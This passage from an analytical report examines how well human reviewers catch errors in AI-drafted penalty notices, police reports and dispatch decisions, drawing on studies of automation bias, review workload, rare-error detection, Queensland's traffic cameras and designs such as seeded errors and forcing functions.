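Checking the sources was sensible and usually worked, because CORA was right more often when its sources supported its answer. It failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so some of those questions may have been harder. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that a genuine photograph attached to a wrong penalty notice would reassure the officer reviewing it.

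In another randomised trial, the AI's errors did far less harm to pathologists' accuracy. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations made with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error. These pathologists were doing a familiar task and could examine the tissue for themselves. An officer with a clear photograph of a number plate is in a similar position, but one who has only the agent's summary of a 20-minute video cannot check the evidence directly.

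### Why some experiments find no automation bias

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who do many small tasks for money and have a reason to rush. These workers made judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Some studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

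The survey suggests that much of the bias in experiments may come from participants who have no incentive to check. This fits the model in which reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The bias may therefore be smaller in agencies whose reviewers know the job and care about the outcome than in an agency that gives the approval queue to temporary staff with a target for notices per hour.

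Researchers also mean different things by automation bias. Skitka compared people who had a machine's help with people who had none. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, researchers compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert. Participants judged a teacher's performance after seeing a prediction that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. Participants could still have followed bad advice from both. Similarly, an officer who trusts an algorithm's draft no more than a colleague's could still send a driver a wrong notice.

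In the second of these experiments, people used advice selectively. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Trained officials might not do the same in their daily work, where they may have more information and a duty to justify the decision.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes a test in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing, which forecasts where officers should look for crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. The researchers see some promise in this, because officers who don't follow the system blindly can correct its faulty advice. But an officer will also reject good advice that contradicts a mistaken hunch, so the software can do little to correct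 the officer's biases.

Explanations made no difference to the officers' trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, offers a possible reason. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can't easily check a crime forecast, whatever the explanation, but a draft notice that links to the right second of the recording is much easier to check.

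According to the same summary, false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid, which is a form of under-reliance. Emergency alerts that are usually wrong are likely to have this effect. A drafting agent that is usually right encourages over-reliance, so in an agency that uses both, dispatchers could ignore correct alerts while officers approve incorrect notices.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts gave up a correct judgement about 7% of the time, whether or not they were under time pressure. But when they followed wrong advice, their estimates were further from the truth if they had to hurry. An agency that counted only how often reviewers followed wrong suggestions would miss this effect. The finding is tentative, because the study had to discard some of its data and so relied on simple descriptive statistics here.

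Most of these results come from laboratories, simulators or online tasks, and it is hard to say in which direction that distorts them. A student has less reason to check than an officer who might have to defend a notice in court. But people who know that researchers are watching, and who have only six or 16 cases to judge, may take more care than an officer with hundreds of notices to approve. The Finnish tax returns and the trials in Danish and Swedish control rooms involved real decisions, but none involved drafted penalty notices, and no experiment tested enforcement officers working through an approval queue.

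If officers do use suggestions selectively, an agency that measures only their average detection rate could miss the problem. Suppose an agent drafts 100 wrong notices against drivers whom officers tend to suspect and 100 against other drivers. The officers catch 20 of the errors in the first group and 60 in the second. Their overall detection rate is 40%, but the drivers they suspect receive 80 wrong notices and the others receive 40. To find this difference, the agency would have to measure the detection rate separately for each group.

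## How much a reviewer can check

Even an officer who means to check every draft has only so many minutes in a shift. One multiplication gives the time an agency needs:

hours of review = number of items × time per item

At two minutes each, 10,000 draft notices take 333 hours. But an agency that pays for exactly 333 hours will fall behind, because drafts arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and varied checking times, a standard formula gives the delay:

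average wait = time per item × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills.

| Share of time filled | Average wait at two minutes per item |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

At 100% utilisation, when cases arrive on average as fast as reviewers can check them, the queue keeps growing. A draft penalty notice due in several weeks can wait three hours without harm, but an eight-minute wait could be fatal for a caller whom an AI has passed to a dispatcher. A control room therefore has to leave its staff idle part of the time, which is hard to defend in a budget.

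A manager with a growing queue can hire people, send them fewer items, or let them spend less time on each. The last option requires no extra money and can happen without anyone deciding on it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates the effect of checking time with a rule from search theory, which says that a reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining errors in each extra minute. The table applies this rule to the officer who finds 80% of errors in two minutes, assuming that 2% of drafts are wrong. It shows what happens if the number of drafts grows but the 333 hours stay fixed.

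| Drafts | Time per draft | Wrong drafts | Share caught | Wrong notices approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 minutes | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 20,000 | 1 minute | 400 | 55% | 179 |
| 40,000 | 30 seconds | 800 | 33% | 535 |

Doubling the number of drafts more than quadruples the number of wrong notices. The exact numbers depend on the assumed rule, which nobody has tested on enforcement officers. Reviewers would miss some errors however much time they had, because the file doesn't contain the evidence needed to spot them.

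Sending people fewer items works only if the software can tell which ones need a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its output and the other 29.6%. For 10,000 drafts at two minutes each, the difference is 32 hours of review.

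### Queensland's cameras

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras are a useful test of these calculations because the Queensland Audit Office has published the number of cases at each stage. According to its report *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI flags possible offences and a reviewer at the company that runs the system checks each one. Two people at the state's Revenue Office then review the remaining cases and decide whether to issue a fine.

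| Stage in 2024 | Cases | Share of previous stage | Share of AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | – | 100% |
| Company's reviewers | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
| Fines | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

The AI can assess the same photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt offence, so the first row counts more assessments than vehicles.

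Assuming the company's reviewers spend 10 seconds on each image, their stage takes 2.7 million × 10 ÷ 3,600 = 7,500 hours a year. That is the work of four or five full-time staff, and every extra second per image adds another 750 hours. Without the filter, people would need about 579,000 hours, or some 350 full-time staff. The Revenue Office has far fewer cases, so its reviewers can spend longer on each. If two people each spent a minute on every case, reviewing all 137,000 would take about 4,570 hours.

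The company's reviewers discard about 95% of what the AI flags. The audit office sees an advantage in the high volume of flags, because people can check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves.

About 23,000 (17%) of the cases that reached the Revenue Office did not lead to a fine. This share is not an error rate for the earlier stages, because a reviewer may reject a photograph that shows no offence, one that is too blurred to prove an offence, or a valid one by mistake. The 114,000 fines also include errors. The office later withdrew some fines, but a wrong fine that the driver paid looks the same in the figures as a correct one. To find the error rate, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of both the fines and the rejections.

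The reviewers also never see the 205.7 million assessments in which the AI found nothing. If one in 10,000 of those involved an offence, the AI missed about 20,600 offences, equal to 18% of the number of fines. The transport department audits the AI every week by comparing its results with human assessments, but the audits can reveal missed offences only if they include photographs that the AI cleared.

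The factory worker whose phone was in its windscreen mount received his fine in March 2024. If the review stages already worked as the audit office describes, three people had approved his photographs.

The audit office counts human review among the controls that support accuracy and fairness. It mainly criticised the transport department for never carrying out a full ethical risk assessment of the camera program, so the department did not know whether its safeguards covered every risk. In October 2025 the Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, told a committee that "keeping humans in the loop" was an important control and that staff needed training to check a system's inputs and outputs (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). In its response to the audit, the department said the cameras predated the government's AI policy. It accepted the recommendations and promised to complete the assessment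 by 31 December 2025.

A risk assessment of this kind would not show how many wrong cases the reviewers catch. Some errors also can't be caught by studying the photographs more closely. The committee's chair, James Lister, said that constituents with a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt had for years satisfied police officers with a doctor's letter kept in the glove box, which a camera can't read. Closer study of the photographs would not have prevented Queensland's wrongly applied double demerit points either.

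### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that they seldom find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for objects such as tools and often missed those that rarely appeared. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across a wide range of search tasks, making targets rarer has raised the share that people miss from about 10% to 30–40% or more.

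The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they raise their standard of proof. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people could tell a target from a distractor about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but wanted much more evidence before reporting one.

The bias reverses when targets are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of all the cells were cancerous, but called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous when 90% were.

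If this carries over to Queensland, the company's reviewers may be too ready to answer "no offence" and let some offenders go, because they pass on only about 5% of what they see. Reviewers at the Revenue Office, where 83% of cases end in a fine, may instead be too ready to answer "offence" and penalise some lawful drivers.

Two reviewers may each make less effort, and they may also share the same blind spots. Suppose either reviewer can stop a fine and each catches 60% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%, but if both misread the same photographs, they still catch only 60%. Epping and colleagues point out that people who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes. In their data, taking the majority view of several students reduced most kinds of error but slightly increased misses when only 10% of cells were cancerous, because the average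 student was wrong about the cancerous cells more often than right.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, but an officer approving notices almost never finds out. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. But the students who sorted cells got no feedback in the main part of the experiment. They had only been told how many cells were cancerous, so believing that errors are rare may be enough to produce the effect.

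Professional experience does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The paper tests whether showing people extra known targets reduces their misses, which is the idea behind seeded errors. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and a good drafting agent may be wrong less often than that. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items across millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening.

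### Attention over a long watch

Studies of people on watch go back to radar operators in the Second World War. They have generally found that people detect fewer rare signals as the watch goes on, often within the first half-hour. Reviewing a queue of drafts is similarly monotonous. If 2% of drafts are wrong and each takes two minutes to review, an officer sees a wrong one about every 100 minutes.

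Lapses of attention may explain most of the rare-target effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues gave 60 people 1,420 screens each and asked them to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets.

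That result does not fit easily with the theory that people raise their standard of proof, although both could happen at once. The study relied on what people said about their own thoughts, and they were paid £12 to do a dull task at home. It also compared rare targets with common ones, so it did not measure how attention declines over a shift. But the two explanations call for different remedies, since a reminder to be more suspicious won't help an officer who has stopped reading.

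A dispatcher on a live call has less chance to daydream because the caller keeps demanding answers, although long gaps between calls at night could bring the problem back.

### From pictures to documents

A wrong date in a penalty notice looks like any other date, so it is probably harder to find than a target in a picture, where the searcher knows what the target looks like and has everything on the screen. But a notice has a fixed list of fields, and an officer who checks them in order relies less on an error standing out.

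Researchers have planted errors in AI output to measure what share of them reviewers catch. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments.

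Even with a false objection rate of only 10%, most objections would be mistaken, as most of the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen were. If 200 of 10,000 notices were wrong, reviewers like these would catch 88 of the errors and object to 980 correct drafts, so only about one objection in 12 would be justified. An agency would therefore be misled if it took a high override rate as proof of careful review.

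The experts also often noticed a problem but did nothing about it. They changed 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they changed after seeing a correct assessment. If an officer doubts a draft but approves it anyway, the wrong notice still goes out.

These studies measure how many errors people miss in AI output, but they don't compare rare errors with common ones. Lijo varied the expected error rate, but its reviewers were AI systems checking short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People might react less sharply, since this reviewer's instructions stated the cost of each check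 and each mistake.

### Does drafting save time once somebody has checked the draft?

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the first randomised trial of AI report writing, which involved police in Manchester, New Hampshire. Of 85 patrol officers, 42 used Axon's Draft One and 43 wrote reports as usual. The researchers used the records system to measure the time from when an officer opened a report to when they submitted it to a supervisor, which included the officer's own check of the draft. Across 755 reports, the difference in time between the groups was not statistically significant.

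| Reports included | Estimated effect of the AI | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 30 minutes faster | 107 minutes faster to 48 slower |
| 732 that took under four hours | 2 minutes slower | 6 minutes faster to 10 slower |
| 496 that took under an hour | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 minutes faster to 4 slower |

The top row is so uncertain because a few reports took extremely long, perhaps because officers left them open while doing other work. In another analysis, which gave less weight to extreme times, the researchers estimated that the AI group was about 2% faster, with a range from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. They conclude that agencies can expect no time savings, which is a little too strong because the trial can't exclude a modest saving. The trial does exclude a saving close to the 82% that Axon was advertising.

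That figure came from a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado. Police Magazine quotes him as saying that his agency was spending 82% less time writing reports. Adams told Proof News, for its article *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that he had suspected the number was "flimsy". The article also reports that an Axon executive told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, a claim that a sergeant in Arizona called "absurd".

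One reason for the gap is that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also enter details of every person and piece of property, and many already used templates for common offences. Before the trial, a report in Manchester took 55 minutes on average. If the narrative took 22 of those minutes, software that wrote it instantly and perfectly could save at most 40% of the time, and the officer would still have to read it.

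Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. The deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the time saved by generating them, according to EFF. Manchester also stopped using the software, in 2024. Many officers there still believed that it had made them faster, Techdirt reports, so a survey of users is weak evidence that the software saves time.

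Newer results are no more encouraging. ADA, the tool that drafts witness statements in Hertfordshire, added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by Adams that the ACLU published. AI scribes that write up doctors' appointments saved only about 13 minutes in eight hours of scheduled appointments (2.7%), and the doctors had volunteered to use them.

Draft One in 2024 ran on a version of GPT-4. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so people spend less time correcting their output but just as much time reading it. OpenAI's announcement said that frontier models could do a set of professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the real speed-up with GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed the output and redone what failed. Even a model that never failed could have reached only 3.6 times, because the expert would still have had to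 review its work.

The same limit applies to Flash Inspector's claim that it turns eight hours of documentation into a 15-minute review. The inspector at the restaurant recorded 20 minutes of video, so a 15-minute review would be too short to watch the footage of even that one visit. The British government's forecast that AI on the 101 line will save police up to £8.5 million a year also depends on how much time staff spend checking what the software does with each call.

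A drafting tool can also save time simply because people check less. Lijo therefore suggests reading any saving beside the extra errors that come with it:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per item ÷ extra errors per item

A tool that saves 18 minutes per notice but lets through three more wrong notices per hundred breaks even if each wrong notice wastes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. The officer in the earlier example lost an average of 60 minutes per wrong notice, so the tool looks well worth using to the agency. Adding the driver's ten hours raises the loss to 660 minutes, which means the tool wastes more time than it saves.

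## How to design the approval step

A reviewer checking a draft notice needs the evidence, enough time to examine it, the authority to reject the draft, and a way to reject it that takes no more effort than approving it. The time available depends largely on workload, but an agency can build the other three into the approval step. Officers have little real authority if they must persuade a supervisor before rejecting a draft, and little evidence if they can read a summary of the recording but can't open the recording itself.

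Extra steps discourage corrections, so an agency can let the officer reject with one click and choose a reason from a short list. If managers want a written explanation, they should ask for one for both approvals and rejections. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions write a justification "before approving or rejecting".

### Looking at the evidence before the AI's answer

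The approval screen can show the photograph or recording first and the draft only afterwards. It can also prompt the officer to record her own judgement before the draft appears, for example whether the driver is holding a phone.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs like these on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the three "forcing" designs, people saw the suggestion only after they had waited 30 seconds with the photograph, committed to an answer, or clicked a button, depending on the design.

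| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording a judgement over looking at the evidence first.

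Across all the questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference, so any gain when the AI was wrong was probably offset by a small loss when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts accuracy when the AI was right at about 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing ones. If the same changes applied to 10,000 draft notices, 2% of them wrong, officers would catch 38 more of the 200 errors but mishandle 490 more of the 9,800 correct drafts. The real loss should be far smaller, because reading a number plate is much easier than judging carbohydrates. Still, these designs make most sense for types of notice that the agent often gets wrong.

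They also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 drafts adds 83 hours, or 25%, to the 333 hours that two-minute reviews would take. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of what ophthalmologists think of designs against anchoring, raises this objection in its title. An agency also can't rely on its staff to choose the best screen, because in the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

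Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who do enjoy it benefited more on the full task, although both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient.

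Draft One has an optional step of this kind. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, the software prompts officers to add details in their own words before it writes the narrative, but they can press "Skip and Generate Draft". Officers in a hurry will presumably skip it. Making the step compulsory would at least capture some of what they saw but nobody said aloud.

On an emergency line, a dispatcher could enter her own priority with one keystroke before the software's suggestion appears. A cardiac arrest alert should appear immediately, because saving seconds matters more in that case than keeping her judgement independent.

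### Blank fields and compulsory gaps

An agent can leave the most important fields blank for the officer to fill in from the evidence. In the bus-lane case, the officer would type the number plate from the photograph, and the records system would compare her entry with the software's reading. If she typed a B where the software had read an 8, the system would hold the notice until somebody checked the photograph again. At five seconds per plate, typing 10,000 plates would take about 14 hours.

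People make mistakes on blank forms too, as the tax experiment showed, but comparing the officer's entry with the software's will catch a mistake unless both have made the same one. For example, both could misread a blurred plate. The number also has to be hidden in the rest of the draft, or the officer may copy it from the narrative. Leaving the number blank would not help catch errors in other fields, such as a wrong address.

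Some companies leave gaps in drafts for a different purpose, to stop officers submitting reports they haven't read. Caliber Public Safety (2026) sells software that turns the details an officer has already entered into a written narrative. Its drafts contain placeholders, which the company calls "Easter eggs", and the officer can't submit the report without editing it. The officer must also confirm that AI helped to write the narrative and that they have reviewed it for accuracy. Thirty-four agencies have the feature switched on. The company's announcement gives no evidence that the placeholders make officers read the sentences around them.

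Draft One marks gaps with instructions in brackets. In a sample traffic-stop report from Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, one gap is for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". This is a good use of a gap because the officer knows the reason and the recording may not contain it. Another is for "any additional actions taken after the warning was given", but an officer could deal with that one by deleting the line.

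Axon requires officers to fill in the placeholders in a draft report and sign off on its accuracy. But EFF (2025) found that officers can quickly delete the placeholders, and that at least three times a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. The logs available to police departments show that an officer requested a draft and signed the declaration, but not what the officer changed. A supervisor therefore can't tell whether an officer filled in a placeholder or deleted it.

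Draft One can also insert deliberate mistakes for the officer to find. If a mistake is as absurd as the Heber City frog, finding it shows only that the officer skimmed the page, since she can spot it without opening the recording. A plausible mistake, such as the wrong street, would test whether she compared the draft with the evidence. But if she missed it, the software would have to remove it before she filed the report, to keep a false statement out of the police record.

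Adding gaps and absurd mistakes to a draft probably makes officers do a little more than click, but it draws their attention to those places rather than to the finished sentences where a wrong name or date is likely to be. The ACLU (2024) calls Axon's measures "purported safeguards", which seems fair until somebody tests them. An agency could run a test by adding gaps to a random half of its drafts, planting the same plausible errors in both halves, and comparing how many its officers catch. To reliably detect an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted errors in each half.

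### Questions about the draft and links to the evidence

The screen can also show the officer a question to answer before she approves. For the restaurant notice, the question might be, "This notice depends on the rear door being a required exit. What evidence shows that it is?" To answer, she would check the building's approved plan.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 214 people. Each person reviewed five AI-written plans with matching drafts. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

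People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest wrong drafts, significantly fewer than those who answered "what if" questions but not significantly fewer than those who had no questions. The claim in the paper's summary that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong, because there was no clear difference from the control group. Doing both exercises did not help further, so adding more prompts seems a poor strategy. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most wrong drafts.

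GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions in the experiment, but a model that has wrongly assumed a door is a required exit might not generate a question about that assumption. For penalty notices, lawyers could write the questions once for each offence, using the points the agency has to prove.

An officer can check a draft notice faster if each factual statement links to the moment in the recording, or the line of the register, that supports it. If a notice makes 12 such statements and each link takes ten seconds to check, she can check them all in two minutes. Without links, she might have to search 20 minutes of video.

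A link can also give false reassurance, as CORA's sources did with the dermatology physicians. To help the officer notice omissions, the screen could show a timeline of the recording and mark the parts that no statement links to. The minute near the end of the visit when the waiters carry away the crates would then be marked, and the officer could play it.

### Extra reviewers and riskier cases

A second reviewer roughly doubles the work of checking, and the benefit is uncertain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that having two people search made them less likely to miss rare targets in some experiments but not in others. Two officers can miss the same things, so the second is more useful if she doesn't see the first one's decision, or if she checks a different source. For the restaurant, one officer could watch the video while the other looked up the company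 that holds the lease.

Agencies can instead give more time to the cases where a mistake is more likely or more harmful. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. An enforcement agency might single out notices that would suspend a driver, charge for a repeat offence or rely on an old register entry.

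IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, with the risk or a confidence score attached, rather than a long log that nobody will read. Reviewers may only need to accept or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let them edit a complicated plan before the agent proceeds.

The framework's example of sorting work by risk is Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the proposed repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rates.

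Shifting review time towards risky cases can help, but only up to a point. The table uses the earlier rule that two minutes of checking finds 80% of errors and each further minute finds the same share of what remains. It assumes 10,000 drafts, 333 hours of review and 200 wrong drafts, half of them in the riskiest tenth of drafts.

| Time for each draft in the riskiest tenth | Time for each other draft | Wrong notices approved |
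|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 40 |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute 47 seconds | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute 7 seconds | 41 |

Ten minutes on each high-risk draft is too long because the officer finds nearly every error she can before the time is up, while the other 9,000 drafts get barely a minute each. At four minutes, a poor risk score does limited damage. If the "riskiest" tenth contained only a tenth of the errors, officers would approve 44 wrong notices instead of 40. But this assumes that officers check the other drafts as carefully as the time allows, and they could easily take less care with drafts labelled "low risk".

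### Random full checks and seeded errors

In a random full check, a reviewer works through a case from the original evidence without seeing the agent's draft, then compares their own result with it. This can reveal omissions and errors that nobody expected, but it is slow. At 20 minutes each, 300 checks take 100 hours. If six of the 300 drafts were wrong, the agent's estimated error rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%.

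That gives the error rate of the agent but not the detection rate of its reviewers. To measure detection, an agency can use seeded errors, known mistakes that it places in the review queue. Suppose it puts one mistake into each of 200 correct drafts and mixes them with ordinary work. Reviewers catch 150, so the detection rate is 75%. The uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

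95% interval = 75% ± 1.96 × 3.1 ≈ 69% to 81%

If 200 of the agency's 10,000 real drafts are wrong, reviewers would approve about 50 of those 200, or between 38 and 62 allowing for this uncertainty. This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The next table splits the same invented result by type of error.

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
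|---|---|---|---|
| Two fields that contradict each other | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| A statement that the recording contradicts | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| An out-of-date company name | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| A missing fact in the recipient's favour | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The detection rate for real errors would be about 67%, not 75%, if 10% of the agent's real errors were contradictory fields, 20% were conflicts with the recording, 30% were wrong names and 40% were omissions. An agency can use its random full checks to find out what mix of errors to plant.

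A test of this size can't rank individual officers. An officer who catches 15 of 20 seeded errors also has a detection rate of 75%, but the interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The test would also miss small improvements. If the detection rate were 80% in a second test with 200 errors, chance could easily explain the difference.

Seeded errors are more informative than the override rate and response time, the measures IMDA suggests tracking. IMDA notes that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a short response time a sign of fatigue or automation bias. But officers who carefully check an excellent agent will also rarely override it, and an experienced officer may simply be quick. Only a test with known answers, such as seeded errors, can distinguish between these explanations.

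Airports have long used a similar test. They use software to project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real baggage, and tell the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. Many countries require this. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

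Screeners at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the fake threats, but they might not catch as many real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. The researchers warn that screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of weapons. An enforcement agency can reduce this risk by copying real errors from past notices into its tests, such as errors in notices that drivers successfully contested.

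Planting targets can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared on one screen in ten. They found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms, when the researchers added 50 screens with feedback to the usual 250. They also searched slightly longer before deciding a screen had no target. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common.

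In the version of the experiment where every added screen had a target, targets appeared on a quarter of all screens. An agency that plants 200 errors among 10,000 drafts raises the share of wrong drafts only from 2% to about 4%, so it should expect a smaller benefit than the experiment found. In another experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and mostly got better at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. If an agency plants only number-plate errors, officers may get better at catching those without getting better at noticing omissions.

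Seeding may also give an officer a reason to check. In the earlier model, she stopped checking when fewer than about 4.2% of drafts were wrong. If missing a seeded error means an hour of retraining, the same as her average loss from missing a real one, then adding 226 seeded errors to 10,000 drafts brings the share back up to 4.2%. Reviewing those 226 takes 7.5 hours. Re-checking approved notices could have the same effect by raising her average loss from a missed error, but the agency would have to re-check about 27% of them, which would take 90 hours even at two minutes each.

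The records system must record which draft notices contain planted errors and block them from being issued, without marking them on the reviewer's screen. Emergency services should not plant errors in live calls. They can replay recorded calls with a wrong suggested priority and see whether dispatchers correct it.

### Letting AI raise a priority but not lower it

Because waiting for approval can itself harm a patient, a control room could let the software raise a call's priority by itself but never lower it. It would then use this rule:

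priority used = the higher of the dispatcher's priority and the software's

Suppose that, in 10,000 calls, the software suggests raising the priority of 300 and lowering the priority of 1,000. Of these suggestions, 60 increases are correct and 20 reductions are dangerous mistakes. Dispatchers reviewing them accept 40 of the 60 correct increases and 60 of the 240 mistaken ones. They reject 12 of the 20 dangerous reductions and accept all 980 correct ones.

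| Rule | Seriously ill patients given too low a priority | Unneeded increases | Calls correctly lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher approves every change | 28 | 60 | 980 |
| AI raises alone, a dispatcher approves reductions | 8 | 240 | 980 |
| AI raises alone and never suggests reductions | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| AI raises and lowers alone | 20 | 240 | 980 |

In this example, letting the software raise priorities without approval protects 20 more patients than requiring approval for every change, but it also causes 180 more unneeded increases, or nine for each extra patient protected. The first rule would also perform worse in practice than in this example, because dispatchers will approve some increases late. Choosing between the second and third rules depends on whether the service has the capacity to send a full response to those 980 calls. Seattle's nurse-line prompts fit the second rule,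 since the software suggests a lower response but a dispatcher has to agree.

Raising a call's priority can also cause harm, because it can push other patients down the queue without anyone's approval. A service could limit how many calls the software may raise in an hour and ask a dispatcher to approve any beyond that. It should also let dispatchers reverse an increase as easily as they accept one. Dispatchers can usually turn an ambulance round, which is one reason letting the software send one is safer than letting it hold one back.

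American rules for software that triages medical scans take a similar approach. The software alerts clinicians to urgent scans but doesn't remove any case from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every patient, according to the text on FindLaw. The FDA's description of these products limits them to triage and notification. A radiologist therefore still reads the scans that the software fails to flag, although they may wait longer behind flagged scans.

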